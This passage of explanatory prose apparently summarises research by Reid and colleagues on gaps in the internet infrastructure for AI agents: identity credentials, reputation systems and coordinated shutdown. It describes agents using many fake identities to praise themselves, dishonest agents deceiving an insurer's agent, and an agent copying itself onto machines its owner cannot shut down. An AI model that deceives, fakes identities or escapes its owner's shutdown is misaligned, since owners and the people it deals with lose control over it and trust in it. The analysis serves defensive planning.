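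On the open internet, the technical standards for checking an agent's identity are mostly ready, but no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with Let's Encrypt, a service that made secure connections to websites common by issuing free certificates automatically. No single body has both the standing and the money to create an equivalent for agents. Credentials are also hard to withdraw because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might accept them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

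Without reliable identities, one agent can register under many names and use them to praise itself. Limiting each person to one basic credential would make this harder, but checking documents or phone numbers is difficult on a large scale. Even when reports are honest, summaries of them can mislead, because language models that summarise an agent's reputation tend to give praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports.

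Stopping a failure that has spread across the internet would require companies that run different registries, marketplaces and identity services to act together. No standards body has brought them together to plan for this. It is also unclear whether a company would be legally protected if it halted a shared service over a false alarm. If an agent had copied itself onto computers its owner did not control, the owner could cut off its budget and credentials but might have no way to shut down the copies.

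An organisation can still choose how far to expose itself. The insurer could restrict its public agent to collecting documents and answering standard questions, with no power to approve claims, so that a dishonest agent has little to gain by deceiving it. If the insurer wants its agent to negotiate freely with strangers, it has to treat each one as a possible cheat, however well they have behaved so far.
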